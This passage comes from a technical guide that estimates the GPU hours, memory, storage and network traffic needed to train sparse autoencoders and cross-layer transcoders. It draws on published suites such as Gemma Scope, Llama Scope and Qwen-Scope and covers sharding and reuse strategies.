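That is nearly a week on one GPU, or about $320 at $2 per hour. The dense cost formula gives 48 hours at 50% efficiency, so a job that fits on one GPU can still be slow.

A team could probably use 16-bit optimiser state for this run. Gemma and its data added about 11 GiB to the SAE's own memory, so the total would be about 65 GiB, which still fits. The 16-bit state would be safer, since the relative error on large activations was 1.2, compared with 2.1 for 8-bit state with stochastic rounding. However, the 16-bit figure comes from a single training run. By the same memory estimate, 8-bit state raises the maximum width on one H100 from about 1.3 million latents to about 1.6 million.

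### Splitting the dictionary across GPUs

Larger models need more than one GPU even with these savings. With bf16 weights, bf16 gradients and int8 state, the Kimi SAE with 1 million latents takes 6 bytes for each of its 14.3 billion parameters, or 86 GB in total, which is more than an H100 can hold.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use several GPUs. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the dictionary and processes different tokens, and the GPUs then average their gradients. This speeds up training but doesn't allow a wider dictionary, because every GPU still has to hold all the weights, gradients and optimiser state.

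Fully sharded data parallel (FSDP) divides all three among the GPUs. To compute a layer, each GPU temporarily collects that layer's full weights from the others. This works well for a language model with dozens of layers, because each layer is a small part of the whole. An SAE has only two large matrices, so collecting one brings half the dictionary's weights onto every GPU. Dividing the weights also always requires more transfers, while the optimiser state can be divided without extra communication, as *LLMQ* (2025) notes in describing a system for training language models on consumer GPUs.

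Sharding by latent suits dictionaries better. Each GPU permanently holds the encoder and decoder weights of its own latents. Ameisen and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Every GPU receives the same batch of activations.
2. Each one computes a partial reconstruction from its own latents.
3. The GPUs add up their partial reconstructions, so that all of them have the complete result.
4. Each GPU runs the backward pass and updates its own weights.

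Each weight and its gradient stay on one GPU. The table gives estimates of the difference for the Gemma dictionary at 32-bit precision, with eight GPUs and a total batch of 4,096 tokens.

| | Dictionary and optimiser state on each GPU | Tokens per GPU | Main exchange at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 72 GiB | 512 | Gradients, 19 GB |
| FSDP | 9 GiB, plus at least 9 GiB of collected weights | 512 | Weights and gradients, 19 GB for each full set |
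| Sharding by latent | 9 GiB | 4,096 | Partial reconstructions, 38 MB |

The reconstructions are about 500 times smaller than the gradients because their size depends on the batch and hidden size, but not on the dictionary's width. TopK needs another exchange between GPUs to find the strongest latents overall. JumpReLU avoids this exchange because it compares each latent only with its own threshold.

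Sharding by latent has also worked well for CLTs, which multiply the network traffic by the number of layers. Draye and colleagues report that it used much less memory per GPU than data parallelism and ran faster, while FSDP still ran into memory limits at larger scales. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but haven't implemented, a way to reduce the traffic further. Each GPU would hold the encoder weights for some of the latents and the decoder weights for some of the output's dimensions, so the GPUs would exchange the few active latents instead of partial reconstructions.

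The language model doesn't have to be split in the same way as the dictionary. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, put a full copy of the language model on every GPU and divided only the SAE. Each copy processed different text, and the GPUs pooled the activations into one batch for the SAE. This arrangement suits models that fit on one GPU, because producing activations takes longer than training the SAE but needs less memory.

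A team training SAEs on several layers can avoid sharding if each dictionary fits on one GPU. EleutherAI's library can place the SAEs for different layers on different GPUs. In its example, eight GPUs train SAEs for every second layer of Llama 3 8B, using no more than 48 GB of memory each.

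## Covering every layer: what published suites cost, and how trained dictionaries are reused

A dictionary for one layer shows what a model represents at that layer. To follow a computation through the whole model, researchers need dictionaries at every layer, often at several sites within each. A few organisations have trained and publicly released such sets, called suites.

### How the number of dictionaries multiplies

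The size of a suite is a product of four numbers:

dictionaries = layers × sites per layer × widths × sparsity levels

*Gemma Scope 2* shows how quickly this grows. It covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with 188 layers between them. McDougall and colleagues list SAEs for three sites in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), in two widths and at two L0 levels:

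188 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 2,256 SAEs

They also list transcoders for every layer at the same widths and L0 levels, each with and without a direct linear connection from input to output:

188 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,504 transcoders

Each of these 3,760 dictionaries also has a version for the chat model, for a total of 7,520. The suite also has more widths and L0 levels at four layers of each model, and dictionaries that span several layers.

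### Where Google's compute went

Google has published more about the cost of the first *Gemma Scope*, from 2024. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three sites, plus a few layers of the 27B model and the 9B chat model. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately. They trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens and used over 20% of the compute that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the blog post announcing the suite, they say they used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute for the larger model whose predictions Gemma learned from.

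The two figures agree well. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion:

0.20 × 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 6.3e22 FLOP, or 35,000 H100 hours

0.15 × 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion = 6.5e22 FLOP, or 36,000 H100 hours

At the assumed price of $2 per H100 hour, the suite would cost about $70,000. The dense cost formula gives an idea of where the compute went. These are estimates for one sparsity level:

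| Width | Coverage | Dictionaries | Tokens for each | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Every layer and site of the 2B and 9B models | 204 | 4 billion | 280 |
| 65,000 | Every layer and site of the 2B model | 78 | 8 billion | 630 |
| 131,000 | Every layer and site of the 9B model | 126 | 8 billion | 3,160 |
| 1 million | Three layers of each model | 6 | 16 billion | 1,980 |
| Various | Transcoders, extra widths, 27B and chat models | 43 | 4 or 8 billion | 490 |
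| Total | | 457 | | 6,500 |

2,000 runs works out to about 4.4 sparsity levels per dictionary, so the total is about 29,000 H100 hours. That total is somewhat below Google's figures, which may also include trial runs.

The compute needed for a suite depends far more on the width of its dictionaries than on how many layers and sites it covers. The six dictionaries with 1 million latents took about 30% of the compute, while the 204 narrowest took only 4%. Training dictionaries with 16,000 latents at every layer and site of Gemma 2 9B, at a single sparsity level, takes about 200 H100 hours, or $400.

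Google's training speed supports these estimates. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch for an SAE with 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight TPU v3 chips, which are older Google accelerators. At 4,096 tokens per batch, 8 billion tokens would take 24 hours. Eight of these chips have about the same peak speed as one H100, so this is close to the 25 H100 hours that the formula gives for such an SAE on Gemma 2 9B.

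### Storage, or more forward passes

The activations for the first *Gemma Scope* filled about 20 PiB. At the assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, renting that much storage would cost about $450,000 a month, more than six times the price of the compute. Google used its own hard drives. Lieberum and colleagues note that generating activations during training, instead of storing them, becomes more attractive if a team knows all its settings in advance.

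He et al. generated activations this way for *Llama Scope*, a suite for Llama 3.1 8B from a team led by Fudan University researchers. It has 256 dictionaries, covering two widths at four sites in each of 32 layers, all at one sparsity level. They report that a single A100 is enough to train SAEs on a model of this size without storing activations.

The compute needed to recompute activations depends on how many dictionaries share a forward pass. For every billion tokens, a pass through Llama 3.1 8B takes about 9 H100 hours. Training on those tokens takes 0.9 hours for each narrower dictionary and 3.6 for each wider one, or about 570 for the whole suite. If each dictionary had its own pass, stopped at the layer that dictionary needed, the passes would add about 1,100 hours and triple the total.

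A single pass could train all 256 dictionaries, but at 16 bytes per parameter they would need 2.7 TB of GPU memory, or the memory of about 35 H100s. A machine with eight H100s could instead train them in six groups, with one pass for each. Six passes take about 53 hours per billion tokens, which adds less than a tenth to the bill. For a team with one such machine, this is much more practical than renting petabytes of storage.

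### What the other suites disclose

In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues announced that *Gemma Scope 2* had involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. The parameter figure is probably conservative. The dictionaries at every layer of the base models have about 1.4 trillion parameters if each width and site is counted once, and about 3.6 trillion if the different L0 levels and transcoder variants are included.

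Google hasn't published the number of training tokens or accelerator hours for this suite, but both can be roughly estimated from its 110 PB of storage. SAEs and transcoders together need activations from four places in each layer. At four bytes per number, as in the first suite, 110 PB would hold activations for about 11 billion tokens from each of the five models. The token budgets were therefore probably similar to those of the first suite. If so, the dictionaries at every layer of the base models took about 93,000 H100 hours, or $190,000, and the 27B model accounted for about half. This estimate excludes the chat versions and multi-layer dictionaries.

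*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. It saves compute by using only the residual stream, with two combinations of width and L0 per model, for a total of 544 SAEs. It doesn't report the training token count, hardware or running time. The team excluded activations with extremely large norms from training because they could make it unstable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the exact threshold is unspecified, so outsiders can't tell which activations were excluded.

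A different Alibaba team disclosed more about a smaller suite. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs. They covered three sites at every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream at the first nine layers of the 8B model. They report the number of training tokens for each model, but not the running time. By the dense formula, the 453 SAEs needed about 2.3e21 FLOP, or 1,300 H100 hours. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed, so training would have taken the 14 GPUs about 26 days at 50% efficiency.

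| Suite | Dictionaries | Tokens for each | Disclosed hardware or compute | Estimated H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Over 2,000 | 4 to 16 billion | Over 20% of GPT-3's compute | 35,000 |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | 3,760 at every layer of the base models | Not disclosed | About 110 PB of storage | 93,000, if token budgets matched the first suite |
| *Llama Scope* | 256 | Not disclosed | One A100 is enough to train an SAE | 570 per billion tokens |
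| *Qwen-Scope* | 544 | Not disclosed | None | 850 per billion tokens |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | 453 | 5, 7 or 9 billion | 14 H20-3e GPUs | 1,300 |

Training the *Llama Scope* suite could have taken anywhere from about 140 to several thousand H100 hours, depending on how many tokens were used for each dictionary. *Llama Scope* reports that storing activations in advance would have taken about 2 TB, which at 8 kB per token is about 244 million tokens. If each dictionary was trained on that many, the whole suite took about 140 H100 hours. With 8 billion tokens each, as for the 131,000-latent SAEs in the first *Gemma Scope*, it would have taken about 4,600.

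A uniform suite can also waste compute on dictionaries that gain little from their size. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with 65,000 latents on the attention output preserved the model's predictions less reliably than SAEs with 16,000. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the wider SAEs split stable concepts into less consistent fragments. A team could test both widths at a few layers before training the wider one at every layer.

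### Using published dictionaries on other text

Reusing a dictionary that someone else has trained avoids the cost of training a new one. Lieberum and colleagues found that running both Gemma 2 and its SAEs in 16 bits instead of 32 had a negligible effect on quality, so users can fit twice as many dictionaries in the same memory.

An SAE's quality depends on the text it is applied to. *Llama Scope* trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Near the end of documents with 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. Lieberum and colleagues compared several types of text and found that their SAEs performed best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. A group studying other languages should measure the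 error on its own text before relying on a downloaded suite.

### From a base model to its chat version

Most suites use base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune a base model on conversations to produce the chat version that people use. If the base model's dictionaries still work on the chat version, nobody has to train a second suite.

SAEs trained on a base model often work on its chat version too. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base models. The prediction loss was similar to the loss with SAEs trained on the chat models themselves.

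Other teams found much the same on newer models:

- On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues tested base and chat SAEs on 1,024 replies from the chat model. The base SAEs increased the prediction loss by only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately.
- On Gemma 2 2B, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base SAE added 0.863 to the loss of the base model and 0.886 to that of the chat model. This is weaker evidence, because the test used ordinary web text instead of conversations.
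- On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues used 4,000 real chat histories and found no significant loss of quality at any layer except the last.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing concepts. It may also add some chat-specific concepts that have little effect on the next token, which would explain why reconstruction degrades more than prediction. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that the base model's features stay relevant but that fine-tuning repurposes them. If so, a latent's old label may no longer fit, and researchers who reuse labels along with a dictionary should check the important ones on the chat model's text.

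Kissane and colleagues found two cases where transfer failed. The SAEs couldn't reconstruct activations with unusually large norms, such as those at the first token. These made up less than 1% of activations, but the reconstruction errors spread to later computations. Transfer also failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed by an unusual amount during fine-tuning. Researchers can check for both problems with a short test on a few hundred thousand tokens of chat.

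If the test shows a problem, the next option is to fine-tune the base SAE. McDougall and colleagues did this for all the chat dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2*. They took user prompts from two public collections, had the Gemma chat models answer them, and continued training the base SAEs on the results. They report that training converged faster and sparsity was more stable than when training from scratch, but they don't say how much compute this saved. If fine-tuning used a tenth of the original tokens, for example, the chat dictionaries for every layer would have taken about 9,300 H100 hours instead of another 93,000. A fine-tuned SAE is also easier to compare with the original, because most of its latents keep their meaning.

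The choice of training text seems to matter for chat models. *Breaking the Block* introduces FAST, which trains SAEs on unbroken conversations. The usual method joins unrelated texts and cuts them into blocks of equal length. On Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of FAST's latents scored high for interpretability, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two versions of the usual method. On Qwen2.5-7B, FAST had an error of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. A post on the same study, *training superior sparse autoencoders for instruct models*, gives 5.20 and 1.51 for the two alternatives. These comparisons don't show that FAST beats a fine-tuned base SAE, but keeping conversations whole adds almost nothing to the cost of training, so it is a sensible choice for fine-tuning too.

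Existing SAEs may also be reusable for compressed models. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) studies versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with some weights removed. Instead of training new SAEs for these versions, the researchers removed at least 25% of the weights from existing SAEs, choosing the amount so that the error was comparable to that of newly trained SAEs.

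### One dictionary for several layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar activations. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, used this to train fewer dictionaries:

1. They ran the model on 10 million tokens and measured the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers.
2. They repeatedly merged the most similar groups of layers, and chose the smallest number of groups that kept the largest angle within a group, averaged over all groups, below a threshold.
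3. They trained one SAE per group, drawing activations at random from the layers in it.

Each SAE trained on 1 billion tokens in total, however many layers it covered. If A is the compute for generating activations, T the compute for training one SAE, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, the saving is

1 − (A + G × T) ÷ (A + L × T).

Generating the activations takes the same compute either way, so the saving is always a little less than the reduction in the number of SAEs.

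| Model | Layers | Groups | FLOP for separate SAEs | FLOP for grouped SAEs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34e18 | 0.77e18 | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73e18 | 2.21e18 | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48e18 | 5.77e18 | 53.7% |

The last layer was too different from the others to join a group, so it needed its own SAE. If the group counts don't include this SAE, adding it lowers the savings to about 35%, 50% and 48%.

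Grouping raised the unexplained variance by about 0.015 and increased the damage to the model's predictions, measured as the relative rise in prediction loss, by 0.62 percentage points. For Pythia 1B, prediction loss rose by 6.4% with grouped SAEs and by 8.1% with narrower SAEs for every layer, trained with the same total compute. A team with a fixed budget would therefore do better to share dictionaries between layers than to shrink them all.

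The choice of groups matters less. Evenly spaced groups gave a rise of 6.6% on Pythia 1B, and on Pythia 160M they did better than groups based on angles. Grouping also leaves fewer latents to label, and automated interpretability scores were about the same as for separate SAEs. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested only small models from one family, so the savings on a model with 60 or more layers are uncertain.

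### Starting from a neighbour's weights

A team that wants a separate SAE for every layer can initialise an SAE with the trained weights from a nearby layer instead of random weights. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues report in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* that this significantly sped up convergence and often improved quality.

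This approach makes it harder to share forward passes, because a layer can't start training until its neighbour has finished. One compromise is to train dictionaries for a few well-spaced layers first, then use them to initialize all the others at once. With six seed layers in a 48-layer model, this takes two rounds, and the other 42 dictionaries benefit from the faster start.

A dictionary trained on one model can also be converted for use on a model of a different size. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) describes how to convert an SAE's weights using a linear map with an offset, fitted between the residual streams of a small and a large model. The researchers found that the two models represent concepts in very similar ways, and proposed training the SAE on the small model to save compute. The converted dictionary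 can't contain concepts that only the large model has learned, so it is probably more useful as a starting point for training an SAE on the large model than as a replacement for one.

### Building multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones

Dictionaries that span several layers are the most expensive part of a suite. *Gemma Scope 2* includes CLTs for its two smallest models and crosscoders for all five. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but its latents reconstruct the activations of several layers (four in this suite).

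McDougall and colleagues started these dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. Simply joining the single-layer dictionaries produced many duplicates, since a concept such as Texas can have a latent at every layer. They avoided this as follows:

1. They started with the earliest layer and selected latents from the front of its dictionary.
2. For each selected latent, they compared the direction it writes with the directions that latents in later layers read, and marked the closest matches as duplicates.
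3. They moved on to the next layer and avoided the marked latents there.
4. They began training with a high L0, based on the combined L0 of the selected latents, and lowered it to the target over 50,000 steps.

Initialising multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones shortened training, because single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to run in parallel. McDougall and colleagues don't say by how much. For one crosscoder, they found that the latents' directions ended training fairly close to their starting values, and concluded that single-layer latents are a good approximation of what a multi-layer dictionary needs. But training may instead have stayed near its starting point and missed a better solution. Comparing the final error with that of a randomly initialised crosscoder would help settle this.

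### Nested widths save less than nested sparsity

The single-layer SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* are Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations well from the first latents alone as well as from the whole dictionary. A user can therefore drop the later latents and keep a smaller dictionary that still works. In principle, one training run can replace several at different widths.

The saving is modest because the widest dictionary dominates the bill. If four dictionaries have 16,000, 65,000, 262,000 and 1 million latents, and all train on the same number of tokens, their combined cost relative to the widest one is:

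1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 1.33

A single nested run would save 25% at most. If narrower dictionaries need proportionally fewer tokens, the saving drops to about 6%. Combining sparsity levels in one run saves much more, because every level takes the same amount of compute to train. HierarchicalTopK, for example, replaced three runs with one.

Quality is the better reason to use nesting. Google says the technique helps SAEs find more useful concepts, although it hasn't published a figure for the effect on reconstruction in this suite. Google still trained SAEs of different widths separately.

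### A short end-to-end fine-tune

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still harm the model's predictions if the part it misses is important. End-to-end training addresses this by running the rest of the language model on the reconstruction and penalising changes in its output. This takes a lot of compute because every training step needs a forward and backward pass through all the later layers.

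McDougall and colleagues instead trained their SAEs in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned a select few end to end. The fine-tuning loss is:

L = (MSE + α × β × KL) ÷ (1 + β)

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. The team recalculates α, the ratio of MSE to KL, during training so that both terms have the same size, and uses β to set how much weight the KL term gets.

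An estimate for an SAE with 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B shows why a short fine-tune is attractive. Each end-to-end token needs about 4.2e10 FLOP, compared with 0.56e10 for ordinary training on stored activations:

| Training | Tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 billion | 25 |
| End-to-end throughout | 8 billion | 190 |
| End-to-end fine-tune (assumed length) | 25 million | 0.6 |

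McDougall and colleagues don't report scores from before and after the fine-tune, so its benefit for these dictionaries is unknown. But the fine-tune takes about 2% of the original training compute, so a team can easily try it on one layer and measure the prediction loss.

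## Training a cross-layer transcoder

A CLT gives each latent a separate decoder for its own layer and for every later one. The extra decoders shorten attribution graphs but account for most of the CLT's parameters. For a 26-layer model, a CLT has seven times as many parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of latents.

### Counting the decoders

In a model with L layers, a latent at the first layer has L decoders and a latent at the last layer has one. If every layer has the same number of latents, the average is (L + 1) ÷ 2, or about half the number of layers. Each latent also has one encoder. Every encoder and decoder is a vector as long as the hidden size, so:

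parameters ≈ latents × hidden size × (1 + L ÷ 2)

Here "latents" means the total across all layers. Dense training still takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute for CLTs on two Gemma 2 models. The formula reproduces both of their figures to within 3%:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 2,304 | 3,584 | 1.56 |
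| 1 + half the number of layers | 14 (26 layers) | 22 (42 layers) | 1.57 |
| Latents | 2 million | 5 million | 2.5 |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 |
| Parameters | 65 billion | 394 billion | 6.1 |
| FLOP from the formula | 3.9e20 | 7.1e21 | 18 |
| FLOP in Anthropic's estimate | 3.8e20 | 6.9e21 | 18 |
| H100 hours in Anthropic's estimate | 210 | 3,844 | 18 |

At $2 per H100 hour, the CLTs would cost about $420 and $7,700. The larger model's hidden size and number of layers account for only a factor of 2.4 in the difference. The other factor of 7.5 comes from choosing to use more latents and more tokens. With 2 million latents and 1 billion tokens, a CLT for the 9B model would take about 510 H100 hours, although a larger model probably needs more latents for the same quality.

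Memory is a bigger obstacle than compute for a small group. At 16 bytes per parameter, the CLT's weights, gradients and optimiser state take 1.0 TB for the 2B model and 6.3 TB for the 9B model, which requires 13 and 79 H100s respectively. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, reports that 16-bit weights work well for CLTs but that the optimiser state usually has to stay in 32 bits, although 8 bits worked in some cases. Using 16-bit weights and gradients with a 32-bit optimiser state takes 12 bytes per parameter, which reduces the number of H100s to 10 and 60.

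PLTs are much easier to fit in memory, because a team can train them one layer at a time. With 2 million latents spread over the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the PLT for one layer needs only about 6 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The layers of a CLT have to be trained together, because the CLT reconstructs each MLP output as a sum of contributions from many layers.

A CLT also needs activations from every layer for each token. Lindsey and colleagues put the storage for 1 billion tokens of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters at more than 130 TB, which agrees with the storage formula. They found that training without shuffling these activations was less stable but had little effect on the final result. Ameisen and colleagues found that it made the results significantly worse, though they suspect that a partial shuffle would work as well as a full one.

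### Why the network becomes a bottleneck

Teams usually shard a CLT by latent, so each GPU computes a partial reconstruction from its own latents. Ameisen and colleagues fill the same share of each GPU's memory with parameters for PLTs and CLTs. A CLT therefore needs more GPUs, but each does the same amount of arithmetic per batch. A CLT also creates more network traffic, because its partial reconstruction has one vector per token for every layer, rather than the single vector per token in a PLT's.

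The GPUs combine their partial reconstructions with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up tables of numbers held on different GPUs and gives each GPU the total. In a common version, each GPU collects the other GPUs' numbers for a different slice of the table, adds them to its own and sends the result to the other GPUs. Each GPU sends about twice the table's size in data, however many GPUs take part.

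The following estimate of the effect for the Gemma 2 2B example assumes 16 H100s at 50% efficiency, batches of 4,096 tokens, four bytes per number and a network speed of 50 GB per second for each GPU.

| | PLT for one layer | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per step | 200 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds |
| Size of the table | 38 MB | 980 MB |
| Time for the all-reduce | 1.5 milliseconds | 39 milliseconds |

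The all-reduce can add as much as 20% to the CLT's step time, depending on how much of it can overlap with the arithmetic. Sparse kernels increase the all-reduce's share of the step time by reducing the arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that these kernels could cut a CLT's FLOP by a factor of up to half the number of layers. If the time fell by the same factor, the arithmetic in this example would take 15 milliseconds, less than half as long as the all-reduce.

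### Splitting the decoder by output dimension

For Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues built a version of the split that Ameisen and colleagues had proposed to reduce network traffic. It works as follows:

1. Each GPU runs the encoders for its own latents.
2. The GPUs send one another the positions and strengths of the active latents.
3. Each GPU holds a slice of every decoder vector. It uses all the active latents to predict its own slice of the MLP outputs, at every layer.
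4. It calculates the squared error for that slice. The total error is just the sum over the slices, so no GPU needs the full reconstruction.
5. In the backward pass, the gradients for the active latents return to the GPUs that hold their encoders.

For each token of Qwen3-8B, the full reconstruction contains 36 × 4,096, or about 147,000, numbers. The 360 active latents take only 1,440, because the program stores each one as four numbers (its strength, token, layer and position in the dictionary).

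Zhuo and colleagues timed a training step with 8,192 tokens on 128 GPUs:

| Method | Computation and memory access | Communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder split by latent | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.025 s |
| Decoder split by output dimension, dense | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 0.552 s |
| Decoder split by output dimension, sparse | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 0.355 s |

The new split made training 1.9 times as fast, and adding sparse decoding made it 2.9 times as fast in total. Communication time fell by two-thirds, much less than expected from the size of the active latents. This is probably because the GPUs also have to exchange candidates to find the strongest latents across all of them. Each GPU sends its 360 strongest candidates for every token. If all 128 GPUs share one CLT, that makes 46,000 numbers per token, about a third as many as in the full reconstruction.

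Lindsey and colleagues describe a program that avoids this exchange by selecting the same number of latents on every GPU. The drawback is that latents on different GPUs no longer compete, and the researchers hadn't yet established whether this harms the CLT. They also describe a test on four A40 GPUs in one machine, where splitting the decoder by output dimension raised efficiency from 40% to 48%. This is only a 1.2-fold gain, so a team with one machine has less reason to change its code than a team with dozens.

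### What the published runs took

Anthropic trained CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and with up to 10 million on an 18-layer research model. The table compares the largest of these with two runs by other teams. Each error is the share of the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reconstruct, and errors are only roughly comparable between models.

| Model | Latents | Tokens | Error | L0 | GPU hours |
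|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 | Not disclosed |
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 3 billion | 11.5% | 88 | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | 3.2 billion | 27.1% | 360 | 4,900 (estimate) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 million | 300 million | 20% to 30% | Below 100 | 136 |

Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's hidden size or number of layers. If they matched Gemma 2 9B's, which is only a guess, the largest run would have needed 32 times the compute of the 9B estimate, because it used six times as many latents and 5.3 times as many tokens. That is about 120,000 H100 hours, or $250,000.

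Outside groups can reproduce Anthropic's results using smaller models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports a cross-layer transcoder with an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, figures it describes as consistent with Anthropic's.

The run on Llama 3.2 1B gives the best indication of what open-source software achieves. Draye and colleagues trained this CLT with CLT-Forge in 17 hours on eight H100s. The model has 16 layers and a hidden size of 2,048, and the CLT has 65,536 latents per layer:

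Parameters: 16 × 65,536 × 2,048 × 9 = 19.3 billion

Dense training compute: 6 × 19.3 billion × 300 million = 3.5e19 FLOP

Peak capacity of the GPUs: 8 × 17 × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 = 4.9e20 FLOP

By this count, the run used just over 7% of peak compute, compared with the 50% that Anthropic assumes. At 50%, it would have taken 19 H100 hours instead of 136. The GPUs' true efficiency may have been even lower, because CLT-Forge can switch to sparse decoding during training and skip much of the arithmetic. Slow data loading could partly explain the low efficiency. Draye and colleagues put the activations at about 20 TB before compression. Loading that much in 17 hours would require about 330 MB per second, or nearly twice that if the storage formula's 39 TB is right. They don't report how much of the time went to loading, communication and arithmetic.

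The Qwen3-8B run seems to have had a similar problem. It took 0.355 seconds to process 8,192 tokens, so training on 3.2 billion tokens takes 39 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 4,900 GPU hours. With the original split, it would have taken 14,000 GPU hours. The dense formula gives about 980 H100 hours at 50% efficiency. Zhuo and colleagues don't name their GPU, but if it was an H100, the version split by latent also ran at about 7% of peak. By their FLOP formulas, the sparse version does 56 times less arithmetic, but its computation time fell only by a factor of 2.8, so most of the time probably goes to moving data through memory.

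A team without its own measurements should plan for 7% efficiency rather than 50%. That raises the estimate for Gemma 2 2B from 210 to 1,500 H100 hours, or $3,000, and the estimate for Gemma 2 9B from 3,844 to 27,000 hours, or $55,000. A test run of a few hundred steps would show which efficiency figure is closer.

### From quadratic to linear compute

If the number of latents per layer is fixed, a model with twice as many layers needs twice as many latents, each with about twice as many decoders, so parameters and dense FLOP both grow with the square of the number of layers. *Gemma Scope 2* used sparse kernels to make the effective FLOP grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead.

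The forward pass for the Gemma 2 2B example shows why this works. The estimate assumes 200 active latents per token:

| | Dense FLOP per token | Sparse FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 9.2 billion | 9.2 billion |
| Decoders | 120 billion | 12 million |

Sparse decoders eliminate almost all of the decoding arithmetic, which is 13 times the encoding arithmetic when the decoders are dense. Nearly all the remaining arithmetic is in the encoders, and each latent has only one encoder regardless of how many layers the model has.

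Sparse kernels don't shrink the weights, so memory still grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues split the decoders across many accelerators and used as little data parallelism as possible, to limit network traffic.

Google still released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The report on the suite doesn't explain why it stops there, but says that multi-layer dictionaries remain much more costly to train than single-layer ones. Memory is a plausible reason. With the same number of latents per layer, a CLT for the 4B model would have 3.7 times as many parameters as one for the 1B model, while CLTs for the 12B and 27B models would have 11 and 25 times as many. Google also multiplied the cost by training several versions for each model, at two widths and two L0 levels, with and without a skip connection, and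 then fine-tuning them for the chat models.

### Sharing active latents between layers

Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-8B with a CLT that activated exactly ten latents at each layer. The CLT left 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer.

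The Cross-Layer TopK method sets one limit of 360 active latents per token for all layers combined. It scores each latent by multiplying its strength by the combined length of its decoder vectors, then keeps the 360 latents with the highest scores across all layers. After training, most of layers 10 to 22 had 12 to 14 active latents per token, while the last layer had 0.9 on average.

| Method | L0 | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
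|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last two columns are averages over attribution graphs for 100 prompts. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through latents, without passing through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient because it counts each step separately. It is the share of the input to each important node that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes.

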